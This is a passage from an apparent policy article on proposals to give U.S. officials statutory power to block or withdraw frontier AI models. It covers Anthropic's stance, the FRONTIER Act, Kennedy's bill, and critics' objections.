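Anthropic itself supports a statutory power to block models. Two days before the order, Amodei argued for letting officials stop or discourage the release of a frontier model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein notes. According to The Decoder, Amodei compares the agency he has in mind to the FAA, and it could also pull models already in use. On the day the government lifted its order, Anthropic said the rules should be law and apply equally to all frontier developers.

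Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Expensive testing would burden a small competitor more than Anthropic. That is a reason to examine carefully which developers the rules cover, but it has little effect on the case for a blocking power.

Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to his office. The FRONTIER Act began with six sponsors, three from each party (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Kennedy would leave the decision to the company.

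Critics have mostly objected to particular powers, as CCIA Europe did to the Commission's urgent power. Rand Paul went further and blocked Kennedy's bill, even though it gave officials no power to order a shutdown. Rozenshtein leaves open whether the United States should license frontier models, but says that if the federal government intends to switch them on and off, Congress must supply "meaningful standards and a defined process".
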